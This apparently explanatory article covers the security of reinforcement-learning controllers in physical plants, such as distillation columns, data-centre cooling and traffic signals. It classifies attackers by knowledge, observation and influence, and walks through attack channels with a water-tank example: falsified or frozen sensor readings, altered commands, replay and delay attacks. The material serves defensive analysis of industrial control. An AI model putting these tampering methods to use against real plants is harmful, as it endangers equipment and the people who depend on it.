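# Security of reinforcement-learning controllers in physical systems against attackers without access to the model

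## How a learned controller runs a physical system

A reinforcement-learning controller is a program that steers a physical process using a rule that a computer learned by trial and error, whereas older controllers follow a rule that an engineer wrote. The process, which engineers call the plant, may be a distillation column, the cooling of a data centre, a set of traffic lights, a power grid or a robot. The plant and the networked computers that measure and steer it form a cyber-physical system. The learned rule is called the policy, and in most current work it is a neural network. Security researchers study, among other things, what an attacker can achieve without a copy of that network. Much of the answer depends on what the network receives and sends out, how often it acts, and which other devices can overrule it.

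### The control loop

A water tank is enough to show the arrangement. Water flows in at a steady rate and a pump drains it. A sensor measures the level x in metres, and the pump runs at a speed u between 0 (off) and 1 (full speed). The controller computes

u = 0.5 + 0.8(x − 1.0), clipped to the range 0 to 1.

At u = 0.5 the pump removes as much water as flows in, so a tank at 1.0 m stays there. At 1.2 m the formula gives 0.66, so the level falls, and at 0.9 m it gives 0.42, so the level rises. Clipping affects the output only far from the target, where it stops the pump below 0.375 m and holds it at full speed above 1.625 m.

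Each cycle of the loop begins with the plant in some physical state, here the true height of the water. The sensor measures that height, perhaps with noise or a constant offset, and a data network carries the measurement to the controller. The value the controller receives is the observation, which may differ from the true state. The controller applies its policy to the observation and issues an action. The network carries the action to an actuator (a pump, valve or motor), which acts on the plant and changes the water level. The sensor then measures again.

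Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this loop with two equations that amount to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)) and o(k) = h(s(k)). Here s is the state, a is the action, o is the observation and k is the time step. The function f represents the physics of the plant, and h represents the sensor. The controller does not need either function in explicit form, which is a large part of reinforcement learning's appeal for plants that nobody has modelled well.

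In the tank, a trained network would replace the formula. It would take the same reading and return a pump speed, but it would have thousands of weights instead of three constants, and nobody could tell from inspecting them how it would respond to an unusual level.

Real installations seldom let the network control everything. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network in a research factory in Darmstadt, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every 180 seconds, the policy decides which units run and at which of two preset temperatures. A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that normally runs the plant by fixed rules, uses these decisions in place of its own but still controls the pumps and valves. In production mode, the fixed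 rules take over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank is outside 45 to 85 °C. In the design by Garcés and colleagues, a PID controller runs the plant, and the policy only adjusts the controller's three gains within fixed bounds. A PID controller is the standard industrial formula that reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The tank formula is the proportional part of such a controller, with a gain of 0.8. In both designs, the surrounding equipment limits the effect of a bad output from the network.

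### Policy, reward and value

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores each step, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Training searches for the policy π with the largest expected discounted return:

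R(π) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ].

The discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the policy gives to future rewards. A controller that acts every 180 seconds takes 480 steps a day. With γ = 0.99, a reward one day away counts for 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8 percent, of its value; with γ = 0.999, it counts for about 62 percent. The Darmstadt policy failed to exploit daily swings in the electricity price, and Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, along with the reward weighting and the lack of forecasts among the inputs.

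The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. The value of a step equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′, so training algorithms adjust Q(s, a) until it roughly matches r(s, a) + γQ(s′, π(s′)). Some deployed controllers choose the action with the highest Q. Others, including the one designed by Zhan and colleagues, use a separate policy network and need Q only in training.

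For the tank, the reward could be minus the distance from 1.0 m, less a small penalty for abrupt changes of pump speed. In Zhan and colleagues' data centre, the reward combines the cube of each fan's speed (a measure of fan power), the valve openings, and penalties for air that is too warm. Because this puts energy and safety into one number, a policy can offset worse safety with lower energy use, or the reverse. On a test bed with 22 servers, two of the algorithms they compared with their own used less energy but did badly at keeping the air in front of the servers within its temperature limit. It therefore makes sense to count violations separately from the reward, as a safety cost.

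A Markov decision process also assumes that the policy receives the system's full state, but a real controller receives only a partial observation of it. In the Darmstadt factory, each heat store has three temperature sensors, but because the water forms layers, Lademann and colleagues could not accurately determine how much heat a store held. That factory is unusually well instrumented, so most industrial controllers will have less information about the state.

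### Training and deployment

Trial and error on a live plant is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most developers train the controller elsewhere, often in a simulator. Lademann and colleagues built a simulator from component models and calibrated it against measurements. Its totals over two days then differed from the real ones by 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. Zhan and colleagues considered simulators of server rooms too inaccurate, so they trained only on logs of past operation, a method known as offline reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that the value function can be too optimistic in situations the logs do not cover.

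After training, developers usually freeze the weights and install the network. The deployed controller then computes an action from each observation, and the same observation gives the same action (or the same odds, if the policy includes chance) until somebody installs a new version. In the tank, the constants 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 stay fixed. A controller that keeps learning would change the 0.8 while the pump runs, and anyone who could influence its readings or rewards could also influence what it learns. Lademann and colleagues regard learning on their live plant as feasible but leave it to future work, because it requires safe ways of exploring and has to work with little data.

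A controller's behaviour can change even when it is no longer learning. The policy of Garcés and colleagues adjusts the PID gains at every step, and after training it can do so with fixed weights because the adjustments are its output. A fixed policy may also work on several plants. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), one fixed policy held the plasma in position on four simulated versions of a fusion device, each reconstructed from a different experimental run, and recovered from the initial offset within 10 to 19 milliseconds on all of them.

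### Controllers in real systems

Learned controllers have an uneven record in physical systems, and "real-world" in a paper's title doesn't reliably mean that the controller ran one. The best documented case of routine operation resembles the tank example. At the Yokkaichi plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials, a policy sets two valves that hold the liquid level in a distillation column for butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust these valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The engineers trained the policy on a simulator. For six months, operators reviewed its proposals and typed in the ones they accepted, and the engineers then let the policy set the valves directly. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without an operator taking over. ENEOS says that the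 column uses about 40 percent less steam under the policy than under manual control, and that the policy has been in service for more than four years.

The vendor, the automation company Yokogawa, sponsored that article, so the performance figures deserve some caution. For safety, rule-based limits constrain the policy, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch back to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because even in normal operation it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

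The other large-scale use is data-centre cooling, for which the evidence here comes from Meta's own accounts. *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20 percent of supply-fan energy and 4 percent of water at one pilot region. *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, but the savings figures come from the pilot.

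Other cooling results come from trials. Zhan and colleagues ran their policy for a total of 2,000 hours during 2024 in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let them control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. They measured 14 to 21 percent less cooling energy relative to server load than under the standard controllers and saw no temperature violations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent in live experiments at two facilities. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such percentages are not always comparable and may predict little about another site.

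The Darmstadt experiment is valuable because it went less well. Lademann and colleagues compared the learned policy with the factory's ordinary rules, over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real plant:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
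| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The policy was ahead on all four measures in simulation, but only on emissions in reality. Three days is a short run, and the real experiments started from different storage temperatures, so the exact margins mean little. The tripled shortfall in supply temperature is harder to attribute to chance. It occurred without an attacker, even though the simulator was calibrated and the team was careful.

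Learned traffic controllers have been tested far more in simulation than on streets. *Traffic-R1* (2025) describes field deployment of learned signal control as rare. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, cut delay by 4.9 to 19.9 percent, but on a simulated corridor calibrated with data from Coral Gables, Florida. The 11 to 32 percent in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also comes from simulation. Road testing has gone further for learned vehicle control than for learned signal control. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a November 2022 test that put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the I-24 motorway in Nashville to smooth traffic flow.

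Whether a controller is in operation, on trial or simulated matters for security. Attacks on simulated controllers usually target a policy with no safeguards around it, whereas the plants at Yokkaichi and Darmstadt surround theirs with limits and fallbacks. The savings figures describe undisturbed operation and do not show how the controllers would perform under tampering.

### Why an error in a loop is different

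Each action a controller takes changes the plant, and the plant supplies the next observation. A mistake therefore affects what the controller observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

If the level sensor in the tank starts to read 0.1 m too low when the water is at 1.0 m, the controller receives 0.9 m and slows the pump from its normal speed of 0.5 to 0.42. More water now flows in than out, so the level and the reading rise, and the pump speeds up until the reading is 1.0 m and the pump is back at 0.5. The true level then stays at 1.1 m, which is 10 cm too high, even though the pump speed was never more than 0.08 from normal. A tank with a rim at 1.05 m would overflow.

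Feedback can also correct errors. If the sensor reads low for one step and then recovers, the tank ends that step slightly too full, the next correct reading speeds up the pump, and the level returns to 1.0 m. The effect of an error depends on how long it lasts, how fast the plant moves, and whether the plant reaches a limit before the controller corrects it. If the controller is a neural network rather than the formula, an error may also push the plant into states that were rare in training, where the network's next action is less reliable.

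Timing errors show the same dependence. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-signal policies in one simulator and ran them in a second one that stood in for the real street. They degraded the sensors, the execution of actions, the behaviour of traffic and the objective one at a time, and delayed actions did the most damage. The policies decided every 10 seconds, but their decisions took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, when the queues at the junction had already changed. The actions therefore no longer suited the traffic, and their effects fed into later observations. The remedies that worked best against delay predicted what the traffic state would be when the action took effect. These were ordinary engineering faults, and no adversary timed them to do the most harm.

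Counting wrong outputs, the usual way to evaluate a classifier, is therefore a poor way to evaluate a controller. In the tank, every action was a correct response to the reading, and the damage appears only in the true water level over time. An experiment on such a system has to follow the plant through a whole run and record the lost reward and the safety cost.

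## What an attacker without the model may still know

Researchers usually classify attackers by how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), and so can run the policy on their own computer and compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor architecture, but may have other knowledge or access. The term therefore covers both a stranger outside the factory and an intruder who already controls every sensor line, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

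### One label, several attackers

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) compares earlier attacks on learned policies by whether the attacker had access to four things: the network's weights, its structure, the training algorithm, and the training environment, which is the game or simulator in which the policy learned. Huang and co-authors described two black-box attackers that both knew the network's structure and could use the training environment, and one of them also knew the algorithm. The comparison table gives Behzadan and Munir's attacker only the algorithm and the environment. Zhao and colleagues contradict this in their text, where they say the attacker could also sample the network's parameters and architecture from time to time. Their own attacker had none of the four and could only watch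 the policy play and then alter what the policy saw.

Of the things an attacker may still know, the environment varies most in how hard it is to access. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who has no information about the target policy but can interact freely with the unattacked environment. This is easy for a computer game, which anyone can download. For a factory's heating network, the environment is either the plant itself or a good simulator of it, and Lademann and colleagues needed component models and plant measurements to build a simulator. A threat model (the statement of what an attacker knows and can do) that assumes free interaction may therefore describe a hobbyist in one field and an insider in another.

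Loose use of labels such as "black-box" has also produced wrong rankings of attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge". Some papers had claimed that a new attack beat older ones, but had allowed the new attack more access. When Suya and colleagues adapted older attacks to use the same access, they could often overturn such claims. Comparisons between attacks on controllers carry the same risk, and the differences in access are larger because a controller is surrounded by a plant, sensors and actuators.

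### Knowledge, sight and influence

Control engineers had a more exact scheme before most of this work appeared. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies every attack along three dimensions. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when measurements stray from predicted values. Disclosure resources are the sensor and actuator channels the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the channels the attacker can falsify or block, and any direct physical access to the plant.

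They write an attack as a rule

a(k) = g(K, I(k)),

where K is the prior knowledge, I(k) is everything the attacker has read up to time step k, and a(k) is the interference at that step. The disruption resources determine which parts of the system a(k) can reach. Their examples show how freely the three dimensions combine:

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Channels read | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
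| Eavesdropping | None | Some | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks sensor or actuator data |
| Replay | None for the data part | Those to be falsified later | Substitutes old data for current data |
| Bias injection | Limited plant and detector model | None | Adds a constant error to the data |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact plant model | None | Actuator commands |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | All sensors and actuators | All sensors and actuators |

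In a replay attack, the intruder records normal readings and later feeds them to the controller while something else happens to the plant. Teixeira and colleagues cite an experiment that pumped water out of an irrigation system while falsified level measurements hid the loss. They also note that Stuxnet, the malware reported to have disrupted an industrial control system, could record and manipulate data in this way. Recording and replaying the data requires no model of the plant. If the intruder controls only some of the sensors, however, the others may reveal the attack, and preventing that can require knowledge of the plant.

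A zero-dynamics attacker, in almost the opposite position, computes actuator commands whose effects cancel out at the sensors. This requires the exact equations of the plant, but the attacker can do it without reading any channel or knowing anything about the controller. A control engineer would say that this attacker has the model, while a machine-learning researcher would say that the attacker lacks it because the policy is unknown. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) follows the engineers' usage. Its list of white-box assumptions includes a precise plant model, the state estimator's gains, the noise statistics and the detector's thresholds, but not a policy's weights. "Without the model" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it means the plant model or the policy.

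*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead divides attackers into three groups by how much they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). Black-box attackers have minimal knowledge or none. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between, and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Huang's two attackers belong in this group.

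NIST separately lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model may have: query access, and control over the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs at the time of use and the source code. A query is an input that the attacker chooses and submits to the model to see its output. In its general definition, NIST says that a black-box attacker "might have query access", but in its passage on black-box evasion, the falsifying of inputs to a finished model, it assumes that the attacker can make queries.

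Teixeira's disclosure dimension has no clear counterpart among the six capabilities. Query access is the only one that lets an attacker learn from a running model, and it requires sending queries. The list has no separate entry for passive observation, which means recording the inputs, outputs or physical effects of normal operation without choosing the inputs. NIST does note that access to data or code alone can strengthen an attack. The list suits a classifier behind a cloud service, which is NIST's example of query access. NIST also calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces open for normal use. A distillation column has no such interface. The policy controlling it receives sensor inputs over an internal network, so an outsider must first get onto that network or act on the physical process.

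Together, the two schemes describe an attacker of a learned controller by prior knowledge, sight and influence. Prior knowledge is what the attacker already knows about the policy, the plant and the safeguards around them. Sight is what the attacker can learn while the system runs, by listening or querying. Influence is what the attacker can alter. The term "black-box" specifies only one part of the attacker's prior knowledge.

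### A ladder of access

What an attacker knows and can observe can be ranked in levels, where each higher level lets the attacker find out more about a particular policy.

| Access | What it permits | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Running the policy offline; computing exact gradients; searching for the worst input | Nothing about the policy; possibly the plant and its safeguards |
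| Queries that return scores | Seeing how strongly the policy prefers one action to another; estimating gradients from small changes of input | The internal structure |
| Queries that return actions | Finding where the action changes; training a copy on chosen inputs | How close an unchanged action was to changing |
| Passive observation of inputs and actions | Training a copy on the situations that occur in normal operation | Responses to situations that never occurred |
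| Observations alone | Learning how the plant moves under the policy; inferring actions indirectly | The actions and their possible range |
| Recordings of some safe controller for the same task | Learning what safe operation looks like and how the plant responds | Everything peculiar to the deployed policy |
| Only a simulator or knowledge of the task | With a simulator, training a policy of one's own and hoping that the real one resembles it | Any evidence of the real policy's behaviour |

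Published attacks assume very different amounts of knowledge. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) assumes the most. Zhao and colleagues use passive observation of inputs and actions, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a method that estimates a policy's value function from its recorded runs alone. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) extends to an attacker who can eavesdrop only on the observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires recordings, which may come from a different controller, and a simulator or other environment for the task. The *Advantage-based Temporal Attack*, in its black-box form, assumes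 the least knowledge, and its attacker trains a substitute model, which is a policy used in place of the inaccessible one.

The distinction between seeing scores and seeing only actions comes from work on classifiers, and it matters less for many controllers. A classifier that returns only the label "cat" does not show how close it came to returning "dog". The water-tank controller described earlier returns a pump speed, which is a graded number. An attacker who knew that the formula was a straight line could recover it with two queries at readings where the speed is not clipped. For example, readings of 0.9 m and 1.2 m give speeds of 0.42 and 0.66, so the gain is 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8. If the controller only switched the pump on or off at a threshold, each query would show only which side of the threshold the reading was on. Finding the threshold to the nearest millimetre in a tank 2 m deep would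 then take about 11 queries, each halving the remaining range. A neural network's response can bend anywhere, so recovering it takes many more queries than recovering either of these rules, but a graded output still reveals more per query than an on/off one.

Querying a controller in a working plant is also much slower and more disruptive than querying a web service. NIST reports that recent attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The heating policy in Darmstadt makes a decision every 180 seconds, so 1,000 queries to the installed controller would take 50 hours. Each query would require a falsified reading, and each response would control real boilers, so the intruder would disturb the plant for two days while still learning how to attack it. With a private copy of the controller, the same 1,000 queries might take less than a second, and nobody would notice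 them.

The rungs are ordered by how much the attacker knows, but attackers who know more do not always do better in tests. Suya and colleagues improved the best attack for image classifiers that return scores for only the few most likely classes, and it still did worse than existing attacks that saw only the final label. An attacker with scores could have ignored them and used the better method, so the result reflects where researchers had put their effort. A weak result for a better-informed attacker is therefore poor evidence that a controller is safe from less informed ones.

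A lower level of access can also reveal things that a higher one does not. Queries to an isolated copy of a policy show how it answers, but not which situations arise in the plant or how the plant reacts. Logs show both, but they lack some of what queries reveal, so a capable attacker would try to get logs and query access.

### Cases that fit the ladder badly

Someone who buys a robot identical to the target has a copy of the policy but may not be able to read it. The manufacturer may encrypt the weights and confine them to a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that runs the program without revealing it. Suya and colleagues give this arrangement, a protected model on the attacker's own hardware, as the most concrete example of unlimited black-box queries. The buyer is on the third rung, or the second if a diagnostic port shows scores, and moves to the first if the protection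 fails. The buyer also has a copy of the plant and can watch and repeat whole runs, but the purchase gives no way to observe or touch the victim's robot. If the manufacturer has since updated the victim's policy, the buyer's knowledge is out of date.

A contractor with plant logs seems to fit the fourth rung, passive observation of inputs and actions, but that depends on what the logs contain. A controller that acts every 180 seconds produces 175,200 pairs of observation and action a year, but most of them record the same few operating conditions, and an archive may omit some of the policy's inputs or store them at a different rate. If the logs date from before the learned controller was installed, they record a different controller, and the contractor drops two rungs. Those logs can still be quite useful. Zhan and colleagues trained their data-centre policy entirely on logs of past operation,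 so a contractor who holds the same logs has the same training data, although not the developers' choice of reward.

*Baiting AI* (2026) describes such an attacker in unusual detail. The attacker knows the types of signal and their timing from a sister production line, and has a dataset of normal operation from a related process. The attacker does not know the control logic, the PID gains, the safety interlocks, or the weights and thresholds of the anomaly detectors, but does know which families of network the detectors belong to and may receive a noisy alarm signal at most once a second. The attacker can delay messages within a limit but cannot alter any values. The paper calls this grey-box, but its precise assumptions are more useful than the label because another researcher could reproduce them or judge whether a given plant meets them.

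A driver at a junction can see a traffic-light policy's actions, but not the observations behind them. Those observations may be detector counts from every approach, while the driver sees only one queue. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) studied an attacker who also watched only the controller's output, and found a targeted attack feasible. However, that attacker could also alter the output, which a driver cannot do. A driver can still change the policy's next observation without intruding into a network, because a car arriving on an empty side road changes the state of the junction. The driver can therefore make a crude query by arriving and watching the lights, but controls only one car's worth of the input.

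Knowing the training algorithm is of limited use to an attacker. Someone who reads in a conference paper that the operator used PPO, a common training algorithm, may still have no idea what the policy does, because the policy also depends on the reward, the simulator and the random numbers used in training. The information mainly helps an attacker who has a simulator and wants to train a substitute model that resembles the target. Even that attacker may not need it. In an example in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack*, the unknown target is a PPO policy and the attacker trains the substitute with DQN, a different algorithm. An attacker who knows the algorithm but has no access to the model is still a black-box attacker under the strict definition, though NIST's middle category would also fit.

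Knowledge of the equipment around the policy can matter more. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows a system's modes of operation completely but its learned models only in part. A car's modes, for example, include parking and lane keeping, each with its own perception models. The attacker tries to force the system into a chosen mode, such as "stopped". The Darmstadt heating network has comparable modes, since fixed rules take over from the policy outside a certain temperature band. An attacker who knows this band, which cannot be found in the policy's weights, knows when the policy's output affects the network.

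### Full control of the readings without the model

An intruder can make the tank overflow or drain by freezing its level reading, without knowing the policy's formula, querying it or having any recordings. If the reading is frozen at 0.9 m, the controller holds the pump at a speed of 0.42. Matching the inflow takes a speed of 0.5, so the tank fills until it overflows. If the reading is frozen at 1.2 m, the pump runs at 0.66 and the tank drains. The level would hold steady only if the reading were frozen at exactly 1.0 m and the inflow stayed constant. A frozen reading does more damage than the constant 0.1 m error discussed earlier because it removes the feedback altogether. A separate overflow switch would prevent the overflow, unless the intruder also controlled its signal line.

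Experimental papers make the same combination of assumptions, though often not in the title. The attacker in Fan and colleagues' work has no access to weights or gradients and cannot query the policy beyond its normal operation. However, at every control step it reads the complete current observation and may change every number in it, up to a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to each value. In their test on a mobile robot, they altered the compressed form of the camera image before it reached the policy. They describe this as a compromised perception pipeline and did not try to deceive the camera from outside. Even the least informed attacker in Inkawhich and colleagues' work can intercept and alter the input.

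How plausible such an attacker is depends on where the policy runs. Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless link to a server, which returns the actions through a separate channel. An attacker on the camera link could alter the images without access to the policy. An intruder who rewrites data inside the computer that runs the policy is less plausible as a black-box attacker, since the weights may be stored on the same machine. A black-box study of this second case therefore tests its method under a restriction that the intruder might well get around.

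An attacker who has copied the whole policy but cannot reach any sensor, actuator or part of the physical process cannot disrupt the plant. Teixeira and colleagues likewise point out that eavesdropping alone cannot disrupt operation. Knowledge of the policy or the plant helps an attacker do damage with smaller changes and avoid detection. It is useful to an intruder who can alter each reading only slightly and so has to find the changes that matter, but an intruder who can write any value can often manage without it.

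### Kerckhoffs's principle and white-box tests

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs demanded that a military cipher remain secure even after the enemy captures the apparatus. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Designs spread through manuals, former employees and captured equipment and are slow to replace, whereas a key is short, random and quick to change.

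*AWARE-RG* (2026) applies the principle to a tool that answers analysts' questions about how attacks could spread through a cyber-physical system. It assumes an adversary who knows the tool's architecture but not the protected data inside, and who can submit queries, adapting each one to the previous answers. The principle is difficult to apply to a learned controller because the weights, the most obvious candidate for the key, make a poor one. An operator who suspects a leak cannot pick new weights at random. They must be trained to do the same job, so the new controller is likely to act much like the old one. NIST also points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proofs of security. Under the principle, the plant should stay safe even if the weights leak, but the operator can still keep them secret, and an attacker may need time and money to obtain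 them.

*SoK* (2026), a systematization of attacks by colluding adversaries, observes that security research assumes by default that an attacker knows the defences, whereas machine-learning papers use a special word, "adaptive", for such an attacker. *SoK* calls an attacker without this knowledge "naïve".

The same reasoning supports white-box testing. An attacker with the weights can ignore them and do anything an attacker without them can, so if both have equal influence, the best white-box attack is at least as damaging as the best black-box attack. The defender already has the weights, and testing with them avoids having to guess how much a future intruder will know. NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for analysing white-box attacks. It also notes that researchers repeatedly published defences that had withstood weak attacks but then failed against stronger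 ones, including 13 that Tramèr and co-authors circumvented with attacks designed for each defence.

Zhu and colleagues state the reason in the same terms. They call white-box attacks a "principled security-auditing tool" that can expose vulnerabilities which weaker evaluations may miss. Their subject is teams of controllers that learn to cooperate under safety limits, and one of their experiments shows what a weaker evaluation would have missed. In a simulated robot-hand task with six cooperating agents, they falsified the observations of three, changing no value by more than 0.06. The team had learned with an algorithm called MAPPO-Lag. The table gives its task reward and its safety cost:

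| Test | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| Random changes | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| White-box, largest change of action | 614.7 | 0.0 |
| White-box, highest predicted safety cost | 623.5 | 18.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues' cost-directed attack | 626.6 | 21.4 |

An auditor who tried only random noise, or who used the weights only to push the actions as far as possible from normal, would have recorded no violations and passed the controller. The violations appeared when the attack used the critic, the network that predicts future cost or reward during training, to raise the safety cost. Finding them therefore required both access to the model and the right objective. With the three other algorithms that Zhu and colleagues tested, the policies already produced violations without an attack, and the gap between random changes and the best attack was smaller.

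The threat model in that paper understates the access that the attack requires. Its paragraph on knowledge mentions the global state and the agents' algorithms, but the attack also needs the deployed policy and critic models, which appear among the inputs of its algorithm and again in the discussion of limitations. Critics are used in training and an operator does not need to install them, so an intruder who copied the running controller might not find them.

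A white-box test can prove that a controller has a weakness, but a test that does little damage is only weak evidence of security, because the attack may have missed the worst case. On Fan and colleagues' robot, an attack that used the controller's own critic did less damage than one prepared without access to the controller. White-box tests also don't estimate how likely an attack is. The road-vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 judges an attack's feasibility by the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity, and *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that white-box studies tacitly assume a high score on all three. An operator needs to judge feasibility as well as damage when deciding what to repair first.

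A white-box test covers the worst case only for what the attacker knows. The auditors still choose how many sensors the attacker controls and how much the attacker can change each reading. A team of six controllers that withstood every attack on three of its agents, with changes of up to 0.06, could still fail against an intruder who has never seen the weights but can set all six agents' observations to any value.

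## What the attacker can change, and to what end

An attacker can interfere with a learned controller by falsifying its sensor readings or commands, changing its physical surroundings, disrupting message timing, or influencing what it learns. Feedback corrects some of these changes but acts on others, so results for one type of attack don't reliably predict the effects of another.

### Five channels of influence

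In an undisturbed loop, the policy π turns an observation o(k) into an action a(k) = π(o(k)), and the plant moves from state s(k) to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)). The attacker can use each channel to alter a different part of this loop.

| Channel | What changes | What stays genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | The policy receives o(k) + δ(k) | The command reaches the plant as issued |
| Altered actions | The plant receives a(k) + δ(k) | The readings |
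| Shared surroundings | s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k), b(k)), where the attacker chooses b(k) | All readings and commands |
| Delay or loss | The policy receives o(k − d), or the plant receives a(k − d), or nothing arrives | Every value that arrives, but not its timing |
| Learning | The training algorithm receives altered experience and produces different weights | Possibly everything, once training is over |

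Here δ is the attacker's change, d is the delay in steps, and b is the legitimate behaviour of someone who shares the plant or its surroundings, such as another driver or an electricity customer.

Attacks are classified here by which part of the control loop they alter, because the attacker's location can be misleading. Someone who warms a thermometer with a hand alters an observation without touching a computer, since the reading becomes wrong while the room stays at the same temperature. Someone who opens a window changes the room's temperature, and the thermometer's reading is still correct. The mobile-robot attack by Fan and colleagues counts as an attack on observations because it left the robot's surroundings unchanged.

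### The channels in the water tank

If the tank's level sensor reads 0.3 m low, the true level settles at 1.3 m, just as the 0.1 m error described earlier left it at 1.1 m. The sensor then reads 1.0 m, so nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong.

An attacker can instead leave the sensor accurate and subtract 0.2 from every pump command. The pump at first runs at 0.3, so the tank fills. As the level rises, the controller increases its command until it reaches 0.7 and the pump receives 0.5, which matches the inflow. The formula gives 0.7 at a level of 1.0 + 0.2/0.8 = 1.25 m, so the tank settles there. Without feedback, a constant command of 0.5 would be reduced to 0.3 and the tank would overflow. Feedback limits the error to 25 cm, which the sensor shows correctly.

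A better controller helps against the altered command but not against the false reading. Doubling the gain from 0.8 to 1.6 would halve the error caused by the altered command, to 12.5 cm, and the accumulated-error term of a PID controller would remove it. With the false reading, either change would still bring the reading to 1.0 m and the water to 1.3 m. The controller can correct for an altered command only if the pump has spare capacity. The pump cannot run faster than 1, so if the attacker subtracts more than 0.5 from the command, the pump can no longer match the inflow and the tank overflows whatever the controller does.

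Neither attack requires knowledge of the policy. The false reading shifts the water level by 0.3 m under any controller that holds its reading at a fixed target. The attacker needs to know the gain only to predict the water level the altered command will produce.

An attacker upstream can cause the second result without touching the control system. If they open a valve far enough that the pump must run at a speed of 0.7 to match the inflow, the level again settles at 1.25 m. All readings and commands are genuine, so checking that messages are authentic would not detect the attack.

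The effect of a delay depends on how fast the tank responds. Suppose a pump speed 0.1 above the matching speed lowers the level by 10 cm per control step. If the water has stood 10 cm too high and the readings arrive on time, the controller cuts the error to 2 cm in one step. If the attacker delays every reading by two steps without changing its value, the controller goes on pumping after the level has passed its target. The level falls to 16 cm below the target, rises to 22 cm above it, then falls to 32 cm below it, and the swings keep growing until the pump reaches its limits.

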